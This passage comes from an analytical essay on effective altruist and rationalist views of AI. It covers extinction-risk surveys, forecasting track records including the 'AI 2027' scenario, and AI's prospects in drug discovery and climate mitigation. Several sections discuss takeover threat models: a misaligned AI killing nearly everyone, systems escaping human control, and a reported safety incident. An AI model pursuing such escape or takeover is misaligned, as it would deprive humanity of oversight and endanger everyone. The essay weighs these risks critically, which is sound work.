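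Matthew Barnett, who worked at the research group Epoch AI and then co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, is another insider who dissents. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI had stressed how hard it would be to specify human values to a machine. In 2023 Barnett argued that GPT-4 had weakened this argument for alarm, because it could usually judge whether an action was acceptable about as well as an ordinary person. People at MIRI replied that they had always expected a clever system to understand human values, and that the difficulty was making it care about them. Barnett's point still removes one way for things to go wrong, since developers can use a model's understanding when they write its instructions and score its behaviour. He also thinks the lives lost through delay are a strong reason to build AI quickly.

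### What surveys have found

Individual figures favour people who like giving them. Surveys cover more people, though each has its own selection problem.

The Centre for Effective Altruism polled guests at its Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, in February 2026. The organiser of the LessWrong census asks about a global catastrophe from any cause, traditionally defined as one that kills more than 90% of humanity before 2100. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied, according to *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*.

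Outsiders have answered similar questions. AI Impacts, a research group with roots in the rationalist community, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters, people whose predictions had been unusually accurate in earlier contests, debated with experts on AI and other dangers.

| Survey | Question | Median answer |
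|---|---|---|
| Summit guests, 2026 (59 people) | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| LessWrong census, 2024 (236 answers) | Global catastrophe from any cause | 30% |
| Bensinger, 2021 (44 people) | Existential risk from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended | 30% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 (2,778 people, split between versions) | AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
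| Forecasting tournament, 2022: experts | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022: superforecasters | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |

The communities' median estimates are at least five times the outsiders'. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because the summit and census questions covered every cause of disaster, and disempowerment is easier to imagine than extinction. One summit guest put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that people would permanently lose power, though perhaps without a bad outcome.

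Selection probably explains more. People who think the risk is 1% rarely build a career on it, so a poll of people with such careers will miss them. A commenter on the summit results estimated that the guests represented only about 30% of thinking in the field. Bensinger's results looked high even for the field. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* ranked them about fourth highest among some 15 earlier estimates.

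The outsiders' numbers aren't solid either. AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024*, cites the 5% as the researchers' view, and participants in a prediction market set up by DismalScientist (2024) pointed out that the median had been the same in 2022. But when AI Impacts asked some of the researchers about people's inability to control AI causing extinction or disempowerment, their median was 10%. If both groups were reasoning consistently, the second median shouldn't be higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways it could cause extinction.

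In the tournament, superforecasters and experts spent months exchanging arguments, but their estimates barely converged. The middle 90% of their answers on extinction from AI ranged from about one in a million to 37%. The superforecasters' track records are a reason to take them seriously, but they earned those records on questions that could be settled within a few years.

The EA Survey shows how members rank AI as a cause, but it has no question about p(doom). In 2024, about 1,850 people rated how many resources each cause should get, from none to "top priority". AI risk and global health tied for the top, with about 70% of respondents considering each a top or near-top priority. AI risk got the highest rating from 35% of respondents, and global health from 30%. Ballan reports that respondents were divided on climate change, with over a third rating it near the top and about as many saying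 it should get little or nothing. The people most engaged in EA rated AI risk higher than other respondents did, and rated climate change and global health lower.

### Whether the alarmed are a loud minority

Abi Olvera (2026), who joined effective altruism in 2017, complains in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that the public judges the movement by its loudest minority, the people who say AI is more than 50% likely to wipe out humanity. She associates that view with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book she points out MacAskill found disappointing. She says this minority doesn't speak for most people in AI safety, and that most of the people she knows in the field work on specific problems such as chips, cybersecurity and export controls.

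The surveys support her on the numbers. At most a quarter of the summit guests gave a figure above 50%, and only nine of the 59 gave 70% or more. Those answers covered disempowerment as well as extinction, so even fewer could have thought that AI would probably kill everyone. They were a minority even at a meeting about existential risk, so they must be a smaller minority in a movement that also includes donors to malaria charities.

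The median guest still saw a one in four chance of disaster, so it would be wrong to take her to mean that most members aren't very worried. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* draws a comparison with early 2020, when many people said that the coronavirus probably wouldn't be a disaster. It argues that if they had meant there was a 10% chance of a devastating pandemic, that should have been the headline. The members most involved in EA also rate AI as one of their highest priorities, so concern about it isn't confined to a vocal faction.

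Olvera also suspects, based on conversations, that many of the loudest people privately think the risk is smaller but express certainty to spur others to act. The summit guests who gave estimates of 70% or more had little reason to exaggerate, because the organisers published the results without names, but a few anonymous answers aren't enough to establish what public campaigners really think.

### How soon they expect it

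The summit guests estimated when there would be a 50% chance of AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Their median answer was 2033, and 73% gave a date by the end of 2035. Several said they would have given an earlier date if the question had excluded manual jobs, which need robots. Guests who expected such AI sooner also tended to think it more dangerous, though the link was weak.

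LessWrong readers' forecasts vary more. The median answer in the 2024 census put the singularity in 2040, and the middle half of answers ran from 2032 to 2060. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked the similar-sounding question of when machines could do every job, their combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116.

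Some members think it could come much sooner. Late in 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year if trends continued and nobody slowed down. Early in 2026 Kokotajlo saw a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027, but also a 10% chance that it would take until after 2195.

### Forecasts that expected too little

Hindustan Times carried The Economist's judgement that effective altruists have been impressively successful at predicting rapid progress in AI. They have been right about the general direction. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo predicted popular chatbots, systems that reason step by step in words, and American controls on chip exports. He overestimated how far AI propaganda would split the internet into hostile territories.

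The best-known numerical forecast underestimated the pace of progress. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated when a developer would be able to afford to train transformative AI, and her median was about 2050. She used the human brain as a guide to how much computation the training would take, then projected how quickly chips would get cheaper, budgets would grow and better methods would reduce the computation needed.

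Two years later she moved the median to about 2040. She had clearly been too cautious in assuming that better methods would halve the computation needed every two or three years. Researchers at Epoch AI later found that for language models it had halved about every eight months. Over six years, that pace cuts the requirement to 1/512, compared with a quarter if it halves every three years. Nobody can yet say the 2050 forecast was wrong, since transformative AI hasn't arrived, but moving it ten years closer after only two years shows that it had missed something important.

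Christiano and Yudkowsky also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In early 2022 they compared their odds that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave it 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The people most worried about AI were therefore less surprised than others, but they had still thought the result unlikely.

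### Forecasts that expected too much

Yudkowsky, by contrast, at first expected AI to advance faster than it did. Around 2001, when he still hoped to build a superintelligence himself, he thought it might take until about 2008 or 2010. In the 2023 LessWrong census, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would release GPT-5 by the end of 2024, but it came out in August 2025.

The forecast that has received the most attention is "AI 2027", a scenario that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and two colleagues published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company builds AI that can program better than any person by early 2027, uses it to speed up its own research, and has a superintelligence by the end of that year. The scenario has two endings. In one, the company races a Chinese rival and a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and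 keeps control. The authors presented 2027 as a plausible year, though some of them expected these events later.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* criticizes AI papers for often saying that progress has been fast but seldom saying how fast, or whether anyone expected it. "AI 2027" gave numbers that people can check. It predicted that by the middle of 2025, AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. The best published score that summer was about 75%.

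In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their predictions for 2025. They found that what they could measure had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of their descriptions of what AI would be like were on track. At that pace, the 32 months from publication to the end of 2027 would take 49 months, so the events of December 2027 would happen in about May 2029.

That is a moderate miss for such a bold forecast, and a much smaller error than expecting little to happen. But the forecasters graded themselves, which people tend to do generously, and descriptive predictions are easier to judge correct than numerical ones. The predictions they graded were also the easier ones, because the scenario's AI agents were still clumsy assistants in 2025 and the rapid self-improvement on which everything else depends comes later. The forecasters moved their expected dates later during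 2025, then earlier again in April 2026.

### Why a good record on progress says little about extinction

Someone who correctly predicted capable AI has shown that they understand how fast AI improves. Forecasting extinction also requires a view on what goals training produces, whether people would notice the wrong ones, and whether they could stop a system that had them. Barnett and Kokotajlo disagree about nearly all of that, but both expected rapid progress, so the progress itself is no reason to believe one over the other.

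Forecasters also can't learn from their mistakes about extinction risk as they can with other predictions. Cotra could compare her assumptions with two years of data and adjust them, but a person who says that extinction is 80% likely will see the same thing each year as a person who says 1%, until it is too late to learn anything. The Forecasting Research Institute later checked whether the participants in its tournament who were more accurate on short-term questions had been more or less worried about existential risk, and found no clear relationship.

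Predictions about how AI systems behave are better evidence than predictions about their test scores. The Economist noted that many recent safety incidents resemble scenarios that appeared on effective altruist blogs years earlier. The Hugging Face attack does look like a scenario a misalignment theorist might have written in 2015. But the bloggers published many scenarios, and it is easy to remember only the ones that came true. A fair test would need a list, made in advance, of what misaligned systems would be expected to do and not do before they become dangerous. People who think the risk is 1% would also have to agree to the list.

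## The hope that AI will cure disease

For some of the people who fear AI, the hope that it will end most diseases, and perhaps ageing as well, came first.

### The case against ageing

Roughly 150,000 to 170,000 people die every day, mostly from age-related diseases. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, regard this as a catastrophe that medicine should stop. The extropians held this view in the 1990s, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky kept it after they turned to the dangers of AI.

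*The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2002), reprinted in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2005, makes the case as a fairy tale. A dragon eats 10,000 people a day, later 100,000, and the victims are always old. Nobody can hurt it, so the king builds a railway to deliver the victims, and scholars say that being eaten gives human life its dignity. Engineers then work out how to build a missile that could pierce the dragon's scales. The king ignores them at first because he is hunting a tiger that killed one farmer, but at a public hearing a small boy says he wants his granny back, and the crowd sides with the engineers. Twelve years later the missile kills the dragon, and the king, in tears, asks why they started so late.

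The dragon stands for ageing. Bostrom argues that the people in the story plainly had a duty to get rid of it, and that people today have the same duty to end ageing because it is like the dragon in every way that matters morally. He wants more years of health and says extra years of sickness would be pointless. By his count, finding a cure in 24 years instead of 25 would save more people than live in Canada.

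In the story, the chief scientist offers to fire a week before the planned launch, which would save 700,000 people. The king refuses because a miss would set the project back about four years. At 100,000 deaths a day, 146 million people would die in that time, so the extra week of checks is worth it if it cuts the chance of a miss by about half a percentage point.

Yudkowsky's hope of ending death is personal. His brother Yehuda died in November 2004 at nineteen, and Yudkowsky (2004) wrote to three transhumanist mailing lists that Yehuda had been "absolutely annihilated". He rejected every consolation, religious or secular, and said that death was a technical problem that people should solve. He gave $1,800 to his own institute in his brother's memory, and told anyone who objected to the institute to consider a foundation that funds research on ageing. He quoted with approval a friend who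 had said, "We shall have to work faster." Another friend replied that they would have to work smarter. Yudkowsky already feared badly designed AI by then, but he still saw a well-designed one as the best hope of ending death.

Bostrom took much of the speech by the king's moral adviser in the fable from real opponents of life extension, such as the bioethicist Leon Kass. The parody makes their position look sillier than it is. Killing a dragon would leave the rest of society much as it was, but a world without ageing would need far fewer births or room for far more people, and its dictators might never grow old. Bostrom mentions overpopulation only at the end, as a problem for the survivors to solve. He may be right that these problems are better than 100,000 deaths a day, but he assumes this without arguing for it.

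### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the fullest account of how AI would cure diseases. He doesn't call himself an effective altruist, but the essay describes a future that many effective altruists and rationalists hope for.

Amodei starts from what he calls powerful AI, which would outperform Nobel Prize winners in most fields, use a computer as a remote worker does, and work on a task for weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Besides analysing data that people had collected, the copies would choose experiments, run them through robots or human staff, and invent new methods.

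Amodei then asks how much difference extra intelligence makes when other things are scarce. He lists five limits:

- Cells, animals and patients respond at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Some questions can't be answered without data that nobody has collected.
- Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- Laws, habits and ethics restrict what researchers may do.
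- Nothing can break the laws of physics.

Amodei bases his case for speed on the claim that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. One example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial system it comes from, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. The same few scientists tend to make such discoveries, often on small budgets, so Amodei infers that a shortage of talent limits how many are made. Powerful AI might make them ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to be done in sequence.

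Amodei expects that if this happened, people would prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, prevent Alzheimer's, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, and live to about 150. He says the details will almost certainly be wrong.

Some of his extrapolations are generous. He writes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, so people are on track to eliminate most cancer this century. At that rate they would fall by 78% in 75 years, and a 95% fall would take nearly 150 years. He also calls a lifespan of 150 "on trend", because life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century. But most of that gain came from keeping children alive, as he acknowledges, and the oldest people live hardly any longer than they used to. His CRISPR example relies on hindsight, because bacteria have thousands of odd features and nobody in 1990 could have known which one would matter.

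William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reach a similar figure in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, because the amount of research AI systems can do is growing far faster than the number of human researchers. They ask readers to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 taking place in ten years, a pace at which the thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. They expect new weapons and new means of dictatorship to arrive early along with cures, while government officials would still make decisions at human speed. Amodei covers such dangers in other writing, but MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the good and bad inventions as products of the same acceleration.

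### One drug from target to approval

Suppose a company wants to treat a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Its scientists first choose a target, usually a protein they think drives the scarring. They look for a molecule that blocks the protein, adjust it until it is potent and reasonably safe, and test it on animals. In phase 1, a few dozen people take it, mainly to check its safety. Phase 2 tests whether it seems to help perhaps 100 or 200 patients, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing drug in hundreds or thousands. Regulators then review the results.

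Steven Paul and colleagues estimated the laboratory figures below in 2010 from industry data. The figures for later stages come from an analysis of trials between 2011 and 2020 by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group.

| Stage | Typical time | Share that succeed | How far AI could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a promising molecule | 2.5 years | 60% | A lot |
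| Improving it | 2 years | 85% | A lot |
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 1 year | 69% | Partly, since animals need time to show harm |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% | Slightly, through faster planning and recruitment |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% | Slightly, since patients need time to respond |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% | Slightly, for the same reason |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 91% | Partly, through faster paperwork |

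The whole process takes about 16 years, a little longer than the "typical 10-15 year" timeline given in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* (Buntz, 2025). Only about 8% of drugs that enter phase 1 reach patients. If AI cut the first three stages from 5.5 years to one, a drug would still take 11.5 years. Savings on paperwork are smaller. Buntz reports that, according to Anthropic, the drug maker Novo Nordisk cut the time it spends on clinical study documents from more than ten weeks to ten minutes, but ten weeks is about 1% of 16 years.

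AI could help more by choosing better targets. Most drugs fail in Phase 2, often because the protein they target turns out not to drive the disease. Doubling the success rate in that phase alone would double the number of approved drugs, even if no trial became shorter.

### What AI has done so far

The best-known success, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, came before the current chatbots. A protein is a chain that folds into a particular shape, and working out the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In a blind contest in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most of the proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods. DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of its scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists design a molecule to fit it, but doesn't show whether blocking the protein will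 help patients.

General-purpose models can now do some of the design. Anthropic gave its Claude models 15 protein targets and asked them to design binders, small proteins that stick to a target as many drugs do. More than 20% of the designs worked, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*. The company puts the usual rate at 10 to 15%, and two outside firms made and tested the proteins (The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*). This is good evidence about the early stages of drug development, where a test takes weeks.

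Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target for its drug rentosertib, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease that usually kills people within a few years. In a randomised phase 2a trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, 71 patients in China took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, those on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air on average than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less.

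That is encouraging because patients with this disease normally decline. But each group had only about 18 people, the trial was designed mainly to test safety, and the margins of error overlapped, ranging from a gain of 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the drug and from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6 for the placebo. Insilico took about 18 months to get from a target to a molecule worth developing, and then more than four years to reach this small result.

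Of the drugs discovered with the help of AI, zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, had got furthest by the end of 2025. That December, its owner, Takeda, announced that the pill had beaten a placebo in two phase 3 trials. Chemists found it with software that combines physical simulation and machine learning, so some people don't count it as AI-designed. Its target was already well established, and an earlier drug against the same protein was on sale, so its success shows that computers can help to make a good molecule but is little evidence that AI can find the causes of a disease. By the end of 2025, no regulator had approved a drug with both an AI-chosen target and an AI-designed molecule.

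Other candidates have failed. In 2025 Recursion, another AI drug company, dropped its treatment for a disease of the brain's blood vessels after longer follow-up didn't confirm the early signs of benefit. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, found that 21 of 24 such drugs across the industry had passed phase 1, far above the usual rate, but only four of ten had passed phase 2. If AI made no difference, a group of ten drugs would do at least that well in phase 2 about a third of the time. So far AI seems to produce safer molecules, but nobody can yet tell whether it picks better targets.

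### The enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced the first discovery from its new biology laboratory. About 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching genetic databases for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They gathered more than 200,000 candidate genes and picked out 20 for a closer look, work that would take an expert weeks or months (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*). One agent noticed that one of the genes, found in viruses that infect bacteria, sat beside a row of short, repeated pieces of DNA, a layout similar to that of CRISPR. Anthropic named the system ART, and Amodei told the UN Security Council the same day that it might be a new way to edit genes.

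In the laboratory, Anthropic's scientists put the repeated DNA into *E. coli* bacteria and confirmed that it produces small RNA molecules. But they haven't shown that the enzyme works or that it uses those molecules, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but preliminary.

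Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. He had found the enzymes in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. His group had also noticed the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, using the same published experiment that Anthropic's AI later drew on. They hadn't published any of this, but Mestre had shown Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper while using it for work (The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026)). He worries that Anthropic trained later models on what he shared.

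Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on user transcripts, that its biologists can't read them, and that it knew of no published description of the system. It accepts that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, and claims credit only for spotting the pattern around it. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that the company had used Mestre's work. Mestre says he can't be sure, and that "coincidences happen".

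Mestre's claim to have made the discovery first is much stronger than his suspicion about training. Reporters reviewed messages and figures that seem to support his account, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that he and others had known about these systems for years. Even if Claude had no help from Mestre's files, it found something that a small human team had already found. The agents did weeks of work in a day, which still supports Amodei's claim that AI can speed up the search for new biological tools, but not the stronger claim that it can find what good biologists miss.

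### Whether intelligence is what medicine lacks

Sceptics argue that medicine lacks trials, data and working health systems far more than it lacks clever ideas. The history of drug research supports their view. Jack Scannell and colleagues found in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, after adjusting for inflation. Over the same period, scientists learned to sequence genes and to test molecules thousands of times faster. If better tools and more researchers were enough, the number of drugs approved per dollar should have risen.

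A lack of suitable data limits even very capable systems. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that people had spent half a century measuring, and no comparable collection exists of drugs' effects in patients. Anthropic says that genetic databases mix partial genomes with complete ones and label records inconsistently, so an AI agent can easily miss data it needs. The company also says that most AI discoveries so far have been in fields where people can check the answer quickly. A computer can check some mathematical proofs in minutes, but testing whether a drug slows ageing might take decades.

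Once a treatment exists, patients have to get it. Antibiotics have cured tuberculosis since the 1950s, but the disease still kills more than a million people a year, mostly in poor countries.

Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and a small benefit is hard to distinguish from luck. If half of patients survive without a drug, then by the usual statistical standards a trial needs about 1,560 people in each group to detect a drug that raises survival to 55%, but only about 36 to detect one that raises it to 80%. Regulators also move faster when the benefit is obvious, as when they cleared the Covid vaccines in about nine months. He adds that AI could build better cell and animal models, so that fewer drugs fail in people.

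This is a good answer for diseases that kill quickly. But a smaller trial isn't necessarily shorter, and a trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's would have to continue until people in the placebo group fell ill. Amodei proposes using a biomarker, something doctors can measure early that reliably predicts later health. Researchers have relied on such measures before and been wrong. Several Alzheimer's drugs cleared a suspect protein from the brain but did little or nothing for memory. Amodei also concedes that even if people doubled the human lifespan within ten years, they might not know it by then.

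He points out that doctors generally use a drug once it exists. That is fair for rich countries, and he accepts that eradicating infectious diseases worldwide depends on reducing poverty. The sceptics are probably right about the next few years, when AI will mostly supply more and better drug candidates for the same trials. Their case is weaker over a longer period, because much of it assumes that treatments will be no more effective than today's.

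### Narrow tools and superintelligence

AlphaFold and the software used to design the drugs rentosertib and zasocitinib can't make plans, use the internet or want anything, so nobody fears that they will take over the world. Someone might misuse a biological design tool to make a dangerous virus, but that is a different problem from a system escaping control.

Amodei's compressed century needs AI that can do more than AlphaFold. Jonah Cool, who works on life sciences at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that AlphaFold's achievement was incredible, but that the company wants to embed AI in every part of scientists' daily work. A system that runs a whole research programme has to plan, act and pursue a goal for weeks, the same abilities that worry Carlsmith and Yudkowsky. Amodei makes this link himself in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he repeats his definition of powerful AI and says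 that AI at this level alarms him. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also expects superintelligence to cure all diseases and restore youthful vigour. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom criticises their haste, but in *Full speed ahead!* he too thinks the prospects for radical life extension look excellent if somebody builds an aligned superintelligence.

The Claude agents that searched for enzymes fall between AlphaFold and the AI Amodei describes. They are general systems that choose which leads to follow, but people set the task and did all the laboratory work. Their work suggests that AI can speed up parts of biology well before it reaches the level Amodei describes, though effective altruists and rationalists have more reason to fear general agents than AlphaFold.

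How much people would lose by relying on narrow tools depends on what limits medical progress. If the sceptics are right that the limits are trials and data, a superintelligence would still have to wait for trials in patients, and narrow tools could deliver much of the benefit at little risk of a takeover. Their objection is therefore also an argument against hurrying to build superintelligence for the sake of medicine. If Amodei is right that the limit is a shortage of talent, relying on narrow tools would leave most of the cures undiscovered for decades.

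## The hope that AI will help with climate change

Effective altruists and rationalists have written much less about AI slowing climate change than about AI curing disease. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei gives biology a long section but covers climate change in one short paragraph, in a list of ways AI could help poor countries. He expects AI to improve clean energy, ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air, and lab-grown meat, which would reduce the need for factory farming. He thinks these advances could make cutting emissions so much cheaper that many objections to it would no longer matter. He doesn't estimate how far emissions would fall.

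A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum posted the question *Can AI solve climate change?* after seeing plenty there about the dangers of misaligned AI but little about how a well-aligned one could help. Climate change seemed to this reader an ideal problem for AI because it is so complex. Someone replied that people already have most of the solutions and just need to put them into practice, and that the fossil fuel lobby could use AI too.

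The literature is thin partly because most effective altruists think climate change is much less likely than AI to end humanity. Economists and energy analysts outside both communities have done most of the detailed work on what AI could do for the climate.

### What AI could invent and what people would have to build

AI could help to find materials for better batteries and solar cells. Google DeepMind's GNoME predicts which arrangements of atoms would form stable crystals. The economist Nicholas Stern and his co-authors report in *Green and intelligent* (2025) that it has identified more than 2 million theoretical crystals, over 45 times as many as scientists had found before. In 2024 the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined some of the most promising candidates and found scant evidence of any that was new, credible and useful.

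Someone also has to make the material, show that a battery containing it survives thousands of charges, and build a factory that produces it cheaply. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, new energy technologies often take decades to develop. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) attributes about half of the cost gap between European and Chinese batteries to China's more automated and efficient production, so AI might narrow that gap without discovering any new material.

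Improving power grids takes less invention. Grid operators have to match supply to demand at every moment, so they keep other power stations on standby in case the wind drops. Better forecasts reduce the need for standby power. DeepMind used forecasts to raise the value of wind power by about 20%, though the turbines didn't generate 20% more electricity. The IEA estimates that existing AI tools could save the electricity industry up to $110 billion a year and free up 175 gigawatts of transmission capacity.

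Getting companies to use these tools is harder. The IEA points out that most successes so far have been individual case studies. Energy companies most often cite a lack of digital skills as the main barrier, and only about 43% of the world's electricity meters are smart meters, which could supply the data the tools need. Many regulated utilities also earn a guaranteed return on what they spend on equipment, so they can make more money by building a power line than by buying software that makes the line unnecessary.

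By contrast, nobody has yet built a fusion plant that sells electricity. Such a plant would release energy by joining light atoms in an extremely hot gas, which many designs use magnets to hold away from the walls. In 2022, DeepMind and Swiss researchers trained a program to control the magnets of an experimental reactor in Lausanne. Controlling the gas is one of several unsolved problems, and even if all of them were solved, people would still have to license, pay for and build the power stations.

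Researchers could also use AI to look for a cheaper chemical filter to remove carbon dioxide from the air. But carbon dioxide makes up only about 0.04% of air, so even a perfect filter would have to process roughly 1,600 tonnes of air to remove one tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2024 the company Climeworks opened a plant in Iceland designed to capture up to 36,000 tonnes a year. Removing a billion tonnes a year, less than 3% of what people emit by burning fuel, would take about 28,000 plants of that size. A better filter could make each plant much cheaper, but someone would still have to build and power them all.

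Weather forecasting is the easiest use of AI to spread, because a new model is only software. Google's FloodHub forecasts floods up to five days ahead in more than 80 countries, and a British tool called IceNet predicts sea ice more accurately than a leading physics-based model, as Stern and colleagues report. Forecasts help grids use wind and solar power, but otherwise they mostly help people cope with a warmer climate and do little to stop the warming. Flood warnings also don't help people who never receive them or have nowhere to go.

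### How much AI might cut emissions

The IEA's *AI and climate change*, part of its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, gives the more cautious of the two main estimates: widespread use of existing AI applications could avoid 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. IEA analysts writing in the Italian energy magazine RiEnergia put this at around 5% of emissions. The reductions would come from many small improvements, such as finding methane leaks sooner, choosing better routes for vehicles, and controlling heating and cooling so that buildings use about 10% less energy. The estimate excludes any breakthroughs AI might bring.

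It also describes what could happen, not what the IEA expects. The IEA says there is "currently no momentum" that would ensure such wide use, and that the total effect could be marginal even in 2035. People might also use the savings in ways that raise emissions. Self-driving cars, for example, could be more efficient than ordinary ones, but passengers might switch to them from trains and buses.

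Stern and colleagues estimate a much higher figure, 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, from only three parts of the economy. Their total includes other greenhouse gases, converted into the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide.

| Sector | What they assume AI does | Saving in 2035 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Raises the output of wind and solar plants by up to 20% through better grid management | 1.8 |
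| Meat and dairy | Makes alternative proteins tastier and, in the most ambitious case, as cheap as meat and dairy | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | Encourages people to share vehicles, and makes electric ones cheaper and easier to charge | 0.5–0.6 |

The power figure looks optimistic. A wind farm that now delivers 35% of its maximum output would have to deliver 42%. Software can't increase the wind, so the gain would have to come from running turbines better and wasting less of their electricity. The top of the range depends mostly on food, where alternative proteins would have to take 27–50% of the market by 2035, compared with 8–14% without AI.

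The study also leaves out rebound effects and any use of AI in polluting industries. It omits some benefits too, such as savings in other sectors and cheaper finance for clean energy. Its data aren't openly available, so outsiders can't easily check which omissions matter more. I would treat the range as what AI might achieve if nearly everything went well.

Stern's team wanted to improve on two earlier estimates of how much AI could cut emissions in 2030. Microsoft and PwC had estimated 1 to 2.5 billion tonnes, and Google and BCG had estimated 2.6 to 5.3 billion. Neither estimate had been peer reviewed, and Microsoft and Google both sell AI.

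The newest estimate, from the IEA in 2026, is that well-documented uses of AI could save about 13.5 exajoules of energy by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption. At today's average emissions per unit of energy, that would avoid about a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, somewhat less than the agency estimated the year before. But the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* also estimates that economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, which alone could cancel the whole saving.

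### What data centres emit

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and 485 in 2025 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). Their use rose 17% in 2025, while total electricity demand rose 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The agency's projection for 2030 barely changed between its two reports, from 945 to 950 terawatt-hours, as the newsletter post *The IEA Weighs in* points out.

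The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. But the IEA says newer uses, such as video generation and agents, can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer.

In its 2025 report the IEA put data centres' emissions at around 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, which works out at 0.43 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. With the same mix of power sources, their emissions in 2030 would be:

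950 billion kWh × 0.43 kg = about 410 million tonnes

That is just over 1% of the world's current emissions from burning fuel. The estimate is probably a little high, since grids are getting cleaner. The IEA projects about 350 million tonnes in 2035, and its analysts in RiEnergia gave 500 million if people adopt AI rapidly. Even if coal supplied all the electricity in 2030, at about a kilogram of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, the total would be 950 million tonnes. All these figures are below the 1.4 billion tonnes that the IEA thinks AI could avoid. At 410 million tonnes, about 30% of the possible savings would be enough to break even.

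The comparison is unfair to AI in one way, because data centres also handle email, films and everything else online. But companies are already building the data centres, while most of the savings depend on changes that may never happen.

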